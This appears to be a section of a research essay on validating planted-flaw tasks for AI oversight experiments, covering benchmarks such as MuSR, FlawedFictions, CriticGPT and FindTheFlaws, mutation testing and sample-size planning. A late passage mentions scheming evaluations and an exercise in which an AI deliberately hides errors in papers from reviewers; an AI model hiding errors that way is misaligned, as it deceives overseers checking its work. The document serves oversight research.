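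In *LongReason*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the planted material harder to pick out. They took short reasoning problems, had a model spread each problem's facts over several passages, and hid these among unrelated passages that a model had rewritten in a similar style. GPT-4o answered 90% of the original problems correctly. It scored 86% when given only the passages containing the facts and 73% when these were hidden in 128,000 tokens of text. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the surrounding text, though workers could still ignore that text once they had identified it.

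Experimenters can get a closer fit by generating the whole story around the problem. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) did this in *MuSR* for 756 problems, 250 of them murder mysteries. For each mystery, a program picks one of two suspects as the murderer and assigns that suspect a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect gets two of the three, plus a suspicious fact that proves nothing. GPT-4 then breaks each fact down into smaller ones that, combined with common sense, imply it. For example, the story might mention that a suspect has a key to the study and leave the reader to infer the opportunity. Filters reject any breakdown that gives the inference away, such as one that uses the word "motive". GPT-4 writes the story a chapter at a time because it tended to leave facts out when it wrote everything at once.

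Three human readers, deciding by majority vote, solved 94% of a sample of the mysteries. GPT-4 solved 80%, and 78% when asked separately about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. Splitting the question this way did not help, even though it matched how the program had built the story. When GPT-4 also received a solved example, it solved 86% with either method.

Those scores are old, but researchers still use MuSR. *AbductionBench* (2026) includes a run of Gemini 3.8 Flash on it, and *ABACUS* (2026) describes a mystery in which the model Kimi accused the wrong person. The victim had leaked one suspect's choreography to a rival troupe. The other suspect was a coach, linked only to a three-year-old report of a player accidentally swallowing cleaning fluid. Kimi inferred a possible blackmail motive from the report and accused the coach. It had all the relevant facts but weighed them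 badly, which is the kind of failure that critics of synthetic tasks want to study. MuSR can detect this failure because the program set in advance who had a motive, and nearly every reader agrees with that assignment. The drawback is that no part of the story is natural text.

The closest fit to natural text comes from changing something that the text itself asserts, as in the tenant study.

| Set | Natural text | What the experimenter plants | Can workers ignore the rest? |
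|---|---|---|---|
| BABILong | Old novels | Facts unrelated to the novel | Yes |
| LongReason | Collected passages, rewritten by a model | The parts of a short problem | Yes |
| MuSR | None | A story built around its solution | Mostly not |
| FlawedFictions | Old short stories | A change to one of the story's own facts | No |

### Plot holes in old stories

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, created the FlawedFictions set by planting plot holes in fairy tales, myths and other short stories. A girl who can't swim in the first act might, for instance, swim across a river in the third. The method has five automatic stages:

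1. A language model divides the story into three acts.
2. The model lists facts about the characters and setting from the first act, and rates how much each matters later on a four-point scale. Only facts in the middle of the scale stay, because reversing a trivial fact would change nothing and reversing a central one would make the story nonsensical.
3. A model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false, adjusting whatever else has to change.
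4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A filter removes stories in which either later act stayed the same, and those with more than five changes. A model then looks at the altered lines and judges five times whether they create a contradiction. The story stays if at least four of the judgments are yes.

Joining the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts alters and repairs the text in one step, because the later acts still agree with each other. But it can leave extra clues. If the rewrite changes a character's nationality and gives them a new name to match, the old name remains in the first act, and a reader can notice that the names differ without thinking about nationality. The limit of five changes reduces this problem.

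At least three people then checked each story, and a majority had to agree that the contradiction was real. They accepted 207 of the roughly 300 stories that had passed the model's automatic filter, rejecting nearly a third. Without this check, an experimenter would have marked many correct answers wrong.

Ahuja and colleagues added 207 unaltered stories to make a balanced set of 414, with an average length of 731 words. A second set has 97 altered and 103 unaltered fairy tales, averaging 2,703 words. Its answer key is less reliable, because the lead author checked about two-thirds of the stories and hired readers checked only the rest.

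A system can correctly report that a story has a plot hole but misidentify it, so there is also a localisation score. The system has to mark the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict. It gets a point for an altered story if both selections overlap with the correct sentences, and a point for an unaltered story if it reports no error. Always answering "no error" therefore scores 0.50 on the balanced set.

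| | Short stories: error or not | Short stories: localisation | Long stories: error or not | Long stories: localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Comparing sentences in pairs | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
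| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |

Nine undergraduates studying English judged 50 of the short stories and were as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they made different mistakes. The students missed details, whereas models often reported errors that weren't there, for example when a character was bluffing or a fairy tale included magic. On the long stories, o3-mini's localisation score fell from 0.46 at low reasoning effort to 0.07 at high effort.

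In the most interesting row for factored cognition, a small model compared every pair of sentences and reported the most contradictory pair. Checking every pair reliably finds a shared ID among loan records, but here it did far worse than always answering "no error". Two sentences can appear to contradict each other when the story between them explains the difference, perhaps because a character lied or years went by. A stronger model would probably make better comparisons, but it still wouldn't see the story between the two sentences.

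The scores in the table come from models far less capable than today's, so the long stories may no longer be hard for current models. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) later used the set to train small models, but it repeats the same scores for large ones.

### Contracts, papers and code

More recent datasets apply the same idea to texts that overseers might have to check. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used language models to alter more than 7,500 contracts. Some changes contradict another clause, and others contradict the law. Three raters checked a quarter of the material and accepted 98.6% of the changes. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. However, the raters were specialists in language processing, and only one legal expert took part, to confirm that the categories of change were realistic.

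For scientific papers, Xi and colleagues had a model list each paper's main claims and then insert an error that would invalidate one of them. A fresh copy of the same model tried to find the error, and they discarded every error it found. Of 9,154 errors written by GPT-5, 632 were left after this and the earlier filters. The final set has 713 altered papers, and GPT-5, the best of five models, located 39% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages for each paper. This filter makes the test harder, but the errors that no model can find will include some that are not really errors, so a set built this way needs careful human checks.

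Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers without filtering them in this way, and newer models did better on these errors. They kept a clean copy of each paper and put at most four errors in each altered copy, since a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. The best system on astrophysics papers found 71% of the errors, and the best on machine-learning papers found 81%. In astrophysics, the highest detection rate was 91% for numerical errors but only 47% for misreported citations. Checking a citation requires another document, so the dependency extends beyond the text.

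Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found nearly everything in the first version, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as changing it. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that every measure taken had been reported. Unlike a contradiction, a deletion leaves no second passage to compare, so however the workers are arranged, somebody has to know what ought to be there. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand, so a few of them may be faulty.

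Code has the advantage that a program can confirm that a planted fault is real. *BugPilot* (2025) describes bugs that involve changes to several files and show up as a failed test in a seemingly unrelated part of the project. Whether splitting up the review helps depends on the kind of bug. In two mature projects with ten recorded bugs each, *Active-SWE* (2026) found that an agent caught far more of them when it reviewed a couple of files at a time than when it reviewed everything at once. But *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a reviewer who reads one file at a time cannot detect a mismatch between files. In a set that mixes bugs that splitting helps catch with bugs that it hides, the two effects could cancel out, so the experimenter should report results for each kind separately.

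### How much the flaw matters

If a group finds the missing interview hours in the tenant study, the official who commissioned the report will want to know whether this undermines its main conclusion, that most tenants felt less lonely after moving. That conclusion is based on 900 of the 1,200 tenants (75%) saying so.

One expert might work out the worst case. The interviewer had time for 800 two-hour interviews, so perhaps the other 400 never took place. Even if all 400 invented tenants gave favourable answers, 500 of the 800 real ones did too, which is 62.5% and still a majority. A second expert might reply that researchers who invented a third of their interviews can't be trusted about the rest. A third might think somebody got the staffing note wrong and the flaw is harmless. The three disagree even though they have the same facts and have done the arithmetic correctly.

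The real study had two interviewers. The lone interviewer exists only in the altered text, so there is no fact for the experimenter to discover about whether that person invented interviews or cut them short.

Adding more facts can make the answer clearer. If the conclusion about loneliness came from a separate postal survey, almost everyone would agree that the missing hours don't affect it. If the report's main conclusion were that one interviewer can conduct 1,200 long interviews in 1,600 hours, almost everyone would agree that the flaw invalidates it. The murder mysteries in MuSR likewise include enough evidence for nearly all readers to reach the same verdict. The experimenter could also supply a rule, such as "reject any study with impossible figures", but then the task would only test whether the group follows the rule, as happens when an experimenter dictates a discount rate. But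 nobody can plant the right weight for a flaw that informed people still disagree about.

Most existing sets don't measure how much an error matters. Ahuja and colleagues count harmless plot holes and ones that wreck the story as the same kind of error. Liu excludes matters of judgment. Zubeldia and colleagues exclude the significance of the research. They grade their errors from "subtle" to "blatant", but this describes how obvious an error is, and an obvious error can be trivial. Xi and colleagues come closest, since each of their errors is supposed to invalidate a key claim, but that restricts the set to flaws whose importance should be clear. The raters of the altered contracts agreed almost perfectly on whether a meaningful contradiction existed, but they could have done so while disagreeing about how serious it was for the parties.

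A better approach is to grade the two questions separately, using an answer key to check whether the group found the flaw and a panel of experts to judge how much it matters. Each expert should receive the three passages and the main finding, so that none has to discover the problem, and should answer before hearing from the others. The experimenter then reports how the panel split as well as which side won, because with 12 experts the split greatly affects what a score means.

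| Experts who say the flaw undermines the conclusion, and who say it doesn't | Chance that two of the experts agree | Most experts that any one answer can match |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 47% | 58% |
| 9 and 3 | 59% | 75% |
| 11 and 1 | 83% | 92% |

If the panel splits seven to five, no verdict can agree with more than 58% of the experts. Marking the majority's answer as correct would give a protocol full marks for agreeing with seven experts and none for agreeing with five. A fairer method is to have the judge estimate the share of experts who would say that the flaw undermines the conclusion, and to compare this estimate with the panel's 58%. That figure is itself rough, because 12 experts could easily split seven to five when the true share among all experts is anywhere between about a third and four-fifths.

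A large panel of language models is an inexpensive substitute, but if the models are similar, they could be nearly unanimous about a flaw's importance and still disagree with the people affected by the decision. In *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with the ones that a project's maintainers go on to fix, the agents agreed with one another but not with the maintainers.

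The experts' reasons are worth collecting along with their verdicts. If the experts disagree because some think the staffing note is a mistake, the experimenter can add a payroll record that confirms the note and ask again. If they still disagree once they all accept the same facts, they disagree about how much weight to give the flaw.

It also helps to tell a second group about the flaw and ask how important it is. Suppose a group that has to find the missing hours itself concludes that the report is sound, while a group that is told about them has serious doubts. The first group then reached its verdict because it failed to find the flaw, and the verdict is no evidence that its members would have thought the flaw unimportant.

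## Validating planted tasks against natural ones

A planted flaw can be a poor test even when people have confirmed that it is a contradiction. Workers might recognise the edit by its style, or find the problem within a single chapter. They might also lose points for reporting a real mistake in a text that the answer key lists as sound. An experimenter can check for these problems before running any protocol. It is harder to find out whether planted flaws resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make on their own, because that requires a supply of natural mistakes for comparison.

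### Checking the texts first

In the tenant study, the experimenter rewrote a staffing note so that the study had one interviewer instead of two. To test whether such edits leave traces, the experimenter can show readers edited paragraphs without the surrounding text, mixed with an equal number of untouched ones, and ask which look edited. Readers who see no trace will be right about half the time. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from guessing takes roughly 200 paragraphs.

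*CLFEC* (2026), which covers errors in Chinese professional writing, includes a similar check. Two annotators judged whether each of 200 constructed errors and 200 errors from real documents seemed natural. Each annotator called 71.5% of the constructed errors natural, while one called 89.5% of the real errors natural and the other 79.5%. If "natural" counts as a guess that the error was real, the annotators were right 59% and 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

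People can miss a trace that a model would learn to exploit. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models to tell code with inserted bugs from untouched code. Small models had difficulty, but larger ones did better. This result is ambiguous because the larger models may have understood the bugs rather than detected traces of their insertion. The tenant study allows a cleaner test. Its staffing note contains no contradiction by itself, so a model that picks out the note must be relying on its style or plausibility.

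If readers or models pick out the edited report, the experimenter can have the person or model that edited it also reword the staffing notes in the sound reports, without changing the facts. Every report then has traces of editing, so the traces no longer give away the answer.

The next check is for flaws that need less of the text than intended. Suppose half of the reports are altered, and workers who see only the chapter with the staffing note have to say which ones. They should be right 50% of the time, but they are right 65% of the time. If they always solve the reports that leak the answer and guess on the rest, the share *x* of leaky reports satisfies

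0.5 + 0.5*x* = 0.65

so 30% of the reports leak, perhaps because a second interviewer's salary is still in the chapter. The experimenter should repeat the test with every pair of the three passages. Sound reports are essential here. If nine workers each read one chapter and each has a 5% chance of imagining a contradiction, at least one of them will report a contradiction in 37% of perfectly sound reports.

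Some of the "sound" reports may have real flaws, and a system that finds one will seem to have raised a false alarm. Experts should examine a random sample of these reports. If they find nothing wrong with 30, up to about 10% of the set could still be flawed. A clean sample of 60 lowers that to about 5%. Experts should also check the problems that systems report, but they still need the random sample to find flaws that every system missed.

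*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) describes a stricter procedure for research papers. The researchers dropped weak papers before planting limitations in the rest. Human validators then had to confirm that each planted limitation was the most critical problem of its kind in the paper. The final set has 1,000 examples, 112 of which needed revision before they were included.

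### Bugs that people insert and bugs that models write

Researchers often plant errors because natural ones are hard to control. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) planted one verified error in each of 42 examples so that the errors would be comparable across six ways of presenting an AI's reasoning. But planted errors may not be representative of natural ones.

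McAleese's team at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code written by ChatGPT. They tested it on a set of planted bugs and a set of natural ones to compare the two kinds directly.

| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Where they came from | Contractors edited ChatGPT's code | ChatGPT made the mistake and a human rater caught it |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
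| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's | More than 80% of the time | 63% of the time |

The inserted bugs were harder by design. The contractors could consult an AI critic and were told to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT beat people on both inserted and natural bugs, so the main conclusion carried over, but its advantage was at least 4 to 1 on inserted bugs and only about 1.7 to 1 on natural ones.

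A finer comparison between critics did not carry over from inserted bugs to natural ones. Raters strongly preferred a version of CriticGPT that wrote its critique in a single attempt to ordinary ChatGPT on inserted bugs, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. Part of the difference came from ChatGPT's longer training, since CriticGPT did better on both sets than a ChatGPT model with comparable training. Still, someone who had tested only on inserted bugs could have chosen the wrong critic for natural ones.

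The natural set is not a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes either, because a person had already caught every bug in it. Overseers need help most with the mistakes that people miss. To look for these, the team had CriticGPT review answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked it and lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. A second rater working without critiques gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

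The critics did worse on natural errors in very hard problems. Contractors had to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, and an early critic did not help them significantly. The critic had one attempt at each critique, while the solutions were picked from many attempts, so a critic with more computation might have helped.

These models are long out of date. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) suggests how planted errors could also be easier to catch than natural ones. It audits a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers that fail its checks. The checks target a list of likely failures, and part of the audit planted those same failures in correct answers. A check can pass that test and still miss natural errors that are not on the list. On 1,534 benchmark questions with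 nothing planted, the system scored a right answer above a wrong one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and it withheld 35.7% of its correct answers.

Their introduction gives an example of a mistake that such checks miss. Someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical, and the system counts the rows that name the state. It answers 2, but the correct number is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The query is valid, the column exists and the arithmetic is right, but the system has answered a different question. Someone who doesn't know the organisation's habits couldn't tell this from the database.

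How hard a planted error is to catch depends on how it was made. Contractors trying to get bugs past a critic produced hard ones, while failures designed to match a list of checks should be easier for those checks to catch than natural errors. A protocol's score on planted errors is therefore a poor estimate of the absolute rate at which it will catch natural ones.

Researchers can sometimes measure how well planted errors cover natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested this on 100 solutions in which a model had made a multiplication mistake. At the point just before each mistake, the error-planting program generated 10,000 errors, which nearly always included the model's own. Training on planted errors still did not teach models to correct themselves, so planted errors can match natural ones closely and be a poor substitute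 in training. This coverage test works only for mistakes a few symbols long, because a program is unlikely to reproduce a bad argument word for word.

### What software testing found

Software engineers have studied the same problem for decades. They automatically make small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than" or deleting a statement, and count how many of the changed versions, called mutants, a set of tests detects. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults, but that faults inserted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. This matches OpenAI's experience with its contractors. However, only one of the programs in that study had real faults, and a replication with another tool found only a weak relationship between mutants and real faults for the same program.

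Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five large Java programs. When developers discover a fault, they usually add or strengthen a test to catch it in future. For 73% of the faults, the added or strengthened test also detected mutants that the old tests had missed. Tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even when the researchers compared tests only on code that both ran.

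They examined the other 95 faults by hand. Better rules for generating mutants could have covered 32 of them. For the remaining 63, or about 17% of all the faults, they saw no suitable rule. In 37 of those, the algorithm itself was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it.

Changing one claim in a report is much like creating a mutant of a program, but a report can also have a flaw comparable to a wrong algorithm. Suppose the tenant study had interviewed only people who stayed in their new flats, and so missed everyone who left because they were lonely. Every sentence in the report could be true, and no small edit to a sound study would produce this flaw. Planting only contradictions therefore doesn't test whether a protocol can find such a flaw.

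Later work mostly supports this mixed picture. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) draws on about 15 million mutants at Google and provides evidence that tests written to catch mutants can also catch important real faults. It also cites research showing that a typical real fault is more complex than a mutant. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found no earlier systematic study of whether mutants of deep-learning programs resemble real faults.

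In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the comparison for tests written by 11 language models. Across models, the average share of mutants detected correlated strongly with the share of real bugs detected (*r* = 0.863), but within any one model the correlation was weak. By analogy, planted flaws may show which of several reviewers generally finds more real mistakes, but not which of one reviewer's reports to trust. The strong correlation also depends on how mutant detection is scored. A normalised score gave a correlation of only 0.493, which was not statistically significant with so few models.

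All of this assumes that the model started from correct code. When the code already contained a bug, the model often treated the bug as intended behaviour and wrote a test that enforced it. In one case, a function for comparing text wrongly treated identical pieces of text as different when they were stored in different formats, and the model's test required this. A planted flaw is easier to recognise because the reader can use the sound text around it to work out what the altered passage should have said, whereas a natural report can be wrong throughout and still be consistent.

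### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most useful collection for comparing planted and natural flaws in oversight experiments. It consists of five datasets that differ in where the flaws came from. Each pairs difficult questions with long solutions, and either experts or the researchers recorded what is wrong with the flawed ones. The scores below are from a later version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) and show how often the best model identified the actual error in a flawed solution.

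| Dataset | Where the flaws came from | Planted? | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | GPT-4 added an error to an expert's solution, and the researchers reviewed it | Yes | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | GPT-4 drafted a misleading solution, and experts revised most of the drafts | Yes | 69% |
| Python650, programs | GPT-4 inserted a bug, and tests confirmed it | Yes | – |
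| Python650, explanations of the programs | GPT-4 made errors in judging the programs, often when told which side to argue | No, but often provoked | 77% |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4 got an exam question wrong | No | 80% |
| CELS (law, surgery and the invented language Lojban) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made errors while defending each of two answers | No, but half the arguments had to defend the wrong answer | 82–87% |

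The natural medical errors fall between the two planted sets in difficulty, so the table doesn't show that planting makes flaws consistently easier or harder to find. But the datasets also differ in subject, length and scoring. To isolate the effect of planting, an experimenter could ask a model the same question many times, keep its naturally wrong solutions, and plant errors in some of its correct ones. Both kinds of flaw would then appear in the same model's solutions to the same question.

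Planted tasks may be easier than natural ones because most planted errors lead to a wrong conclusion, which gives reviewers a hint that many natural errors lack. When an explanation of a program contained faulty reasoning, the best model identified the fault 77% of the time if the verdict was wrong, but only 40% of the time if the verdict was right. Some of this difference may come from unclear cases, since one human annotator's description of the fault matched another's only 26% of the time when the verdict was right.

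Natural errors also take a lot of work to check, whereas with a planted error the experimenter at least knows what changed. The clinicians who reviewed the medical answers reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet each agreed with the official answer key only 51–59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues marked 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician who reviewed them chose the official answer. The reliable questions are better for scoring, but they are also less disputed.

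### Two natural tasks with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of natural task for judgments that nobody can plant. In the first, experts can judge the answer easily but non-experts cannot, so non-experts use the protocol and experts supply the answer key. For example, officials with no engineering training could use debate to decide whether an inspection report justifies closing a bridge, and bridge engineers could then say whether the officials were right.

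When engineers supply the answer key, it can cover how much a crack matters, which planted tasks leave out, as well as whether the report mentions it. This method also directly measures how much the protocol helps people who could not do the job alone. However, it tests the protocol only up to the engineers' level of expertise, and any mistakes they share end up in the answer key.

AI systems may also make mistakes that experts don't expect. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a research agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under evaluation that it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer may not think to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to catch them. An AI would produce these errors, but the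 ones it hides deliberately may differ in kind from the ones it makes by accident.

The second kind of task uses completed research that postdates the model's training, so the answer key doesn't depend on a panel's opinion of the work. Such projects also include decisions that a short question can't capture. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the meeting notes, code and intermediate documents from a finished project, then comparing how well the agent and people continue the work.

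The supply of suitable projects is small, and each newly trained model makes some of them unusable. Using older models would allow more projects, as Bowkis and colleagues note, but an older model is a worse stand-in for the AI that people will need to oversee. The records also cover only what the researchers did, so if the agent proposes a different experiment, nobody knows how it would have turned out. Projects that reached a clear result may have involved easier judgments than abandoned ones.

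An experimenter can partly combine the two by having non-experts work with AI help on completed research. The answer then doesn't rest on expert opinion, and the people using the protocol still need it.

### A study with three kinds of task

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare two protocols for reviewing long reports. In the summary protocol, nine workers each read one chapter and send a summary to a manager, who gives the verdict. In the question protocol, the manager can also ask the workers questions. Both protocols have the same total budget for reading and writing.

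The experimenter prepares three sets of material, each half flawed and half sound:

- **Synthetic:** invented records of staff, working hours and participants, split into nine files
- **Planted:** recent reports with one altered claim, which have passed the checks described above
- **Natural:** reports from after the models' training cutoff, some of which their authors later had to correct

A verdict counts as right if the manager correctly says whether there is a flaw and, if so, explains what it is. The natural set has the same bias as OpenAI's, since it contains only flaws that somebody has already found.

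The sets should be about equally difficult under the summary protocol, and none should be so easy or so hard that scores bunch together. Even away from those extremes, comparing gains in percentage points can mislead. Going from 70% to 80% accuracy multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by 1.7, while the same increase in odds raises 90% accuracy to only 94%. The experimenter can't easily adjust the natural set, but can make the synthetic and planted sets harder or easier to match it.

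Now suppose the summary protocol is right 70% of the time, and a rise to 80% would be worth having. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *p̄* is their average, the number of questions needed for each protocol is

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

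which comes to about 293, or 586 verdicts in total.

Finding out whether the gain transfers takes many more. Suppose the question protocol raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on planted flaws but leaves it at 70% on natural ones. To detect that ten-point difference between the gains, the experimenter has to estimate four accuracies, and the uncertainty in all four adds up:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.21) / 0.1² ≈ 620

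Each number in the second bracket is an accuracy p multiplied by 1 − p. The comparison needs about 620 questions in each of four groups, or 2,480 verdicts. Adding the synthetic set raises the total to six groups and 3,720 verdicts.

Natural reports will run out before planted ones, and extra planted reports can only partly make up for the shortage. Even with unlimited planted reports, the experimenter would need about 330 natural ones for each protocol.

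Running both protocols on the same reports helps much more, because a difficult report then counts against both. If exactly one protocol is right on 20% of reports of each type, about 306 reports of each type would be enough to compare the planted and natural gains. With unlimited planted reports, 157 natural ones could be enough. A human manager can't review the same report twice with a fresh mind, so this design needs AI managers or two comparable groups of people.

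Asking several questions about each report saves less work than it seems to, because results from the same report can be correlated. With five questions per report and a correlation of 0.2, the experimenter needs 1.8 times as many questions as if the results were independent. Recchia and colleagues accounted for this kind of dependence by resampling whole clusters of related items when they calculated their margins of error.

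### What each pattern of results would mean

The question protocol may or may not beat the summary protocol on each of the three sets, which gives eight possible patterns.

| Synthetic | Planted | Natural | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gain | gain | gain | Questions help facts reach the manager in all three settings | Try natural flaws that took people longer to find |
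| gain | gain | no gain | Natural flaws are of another kind, or need more judgment | Compare results by type of flaw |
| gain | no gain | no gain | Questions help with tidy records but not with prose | Give one worker all the relevant passages and see whether it notices the flaw |
| no gain | gain | gain | The synthetic task lacks something that makes questions useful | Add vague or ambiguous records |
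| no gain | no gain | gain | Questions help with judgments that the other sets leave out, or the natural set has a shortcut | Repeat with new natural reports |
| no gain | gain | no gain | Questions may draw attention to traces of the edits | Read the managers' questions and repeat the style check |
| gain | no gain | gain | The planted set is probably faulty | Have experts re-examine its altered and sound reports |
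| no gain | no gain | no gain | Questions do not help enough to matter | Check that the managers asked sensible ones |

"No gain" here has to mean that the results rule out any gain large enough to matter. With 293 questions per protocol, the margin of error on a gain is about seven points, so an observed gain of three points is compatible with anything from a four-point loss to a ten-point gain. It is a common mistake to conclude that a gain did not transfer because it was significant on one set and not on another. At this sample size, a rise from 70% to 78% on planted flaws would be significant, but a rise from 70% to 75% on natural flaws would not. The difference between those gains is three points with a margin of error of ten, which is no evidence that the true gains differ.

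Critics of synthetic tasks would predict the second pattern, with gains on the synthetic and planted sets but not on the natural one. This pattern has at least two explanations. To tell them apart, the experimenter can sort the natural flaws into contradictions, which resemble the planted ones, and other kinds, such as a badly chosen sample. If the question protocol helps with natural contradictions, the planted set was a good model of those but left out the other kinds. If it doesn't, the planted contradictions were unrealistic. The experimenter can also show managers the relevant passages directly. Managers who still give the wrong verdict have a problem with judgment, which better information flow won't fix.

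The experimenter should sort the flaws before seeing any verdicts, and write down in advance which results would support which explanation. Similarly, Venkat and Anjali fixed their scoring rule, thresholds and four hypotheses before collecting any answers on their second set of questions, then listed every departure from the plan. Sorting also requires a larger sample. If only a third of the natural flaws are contradictions, the experimenter needs about three times as many flawed natural reports to study contradictions with the same precision.
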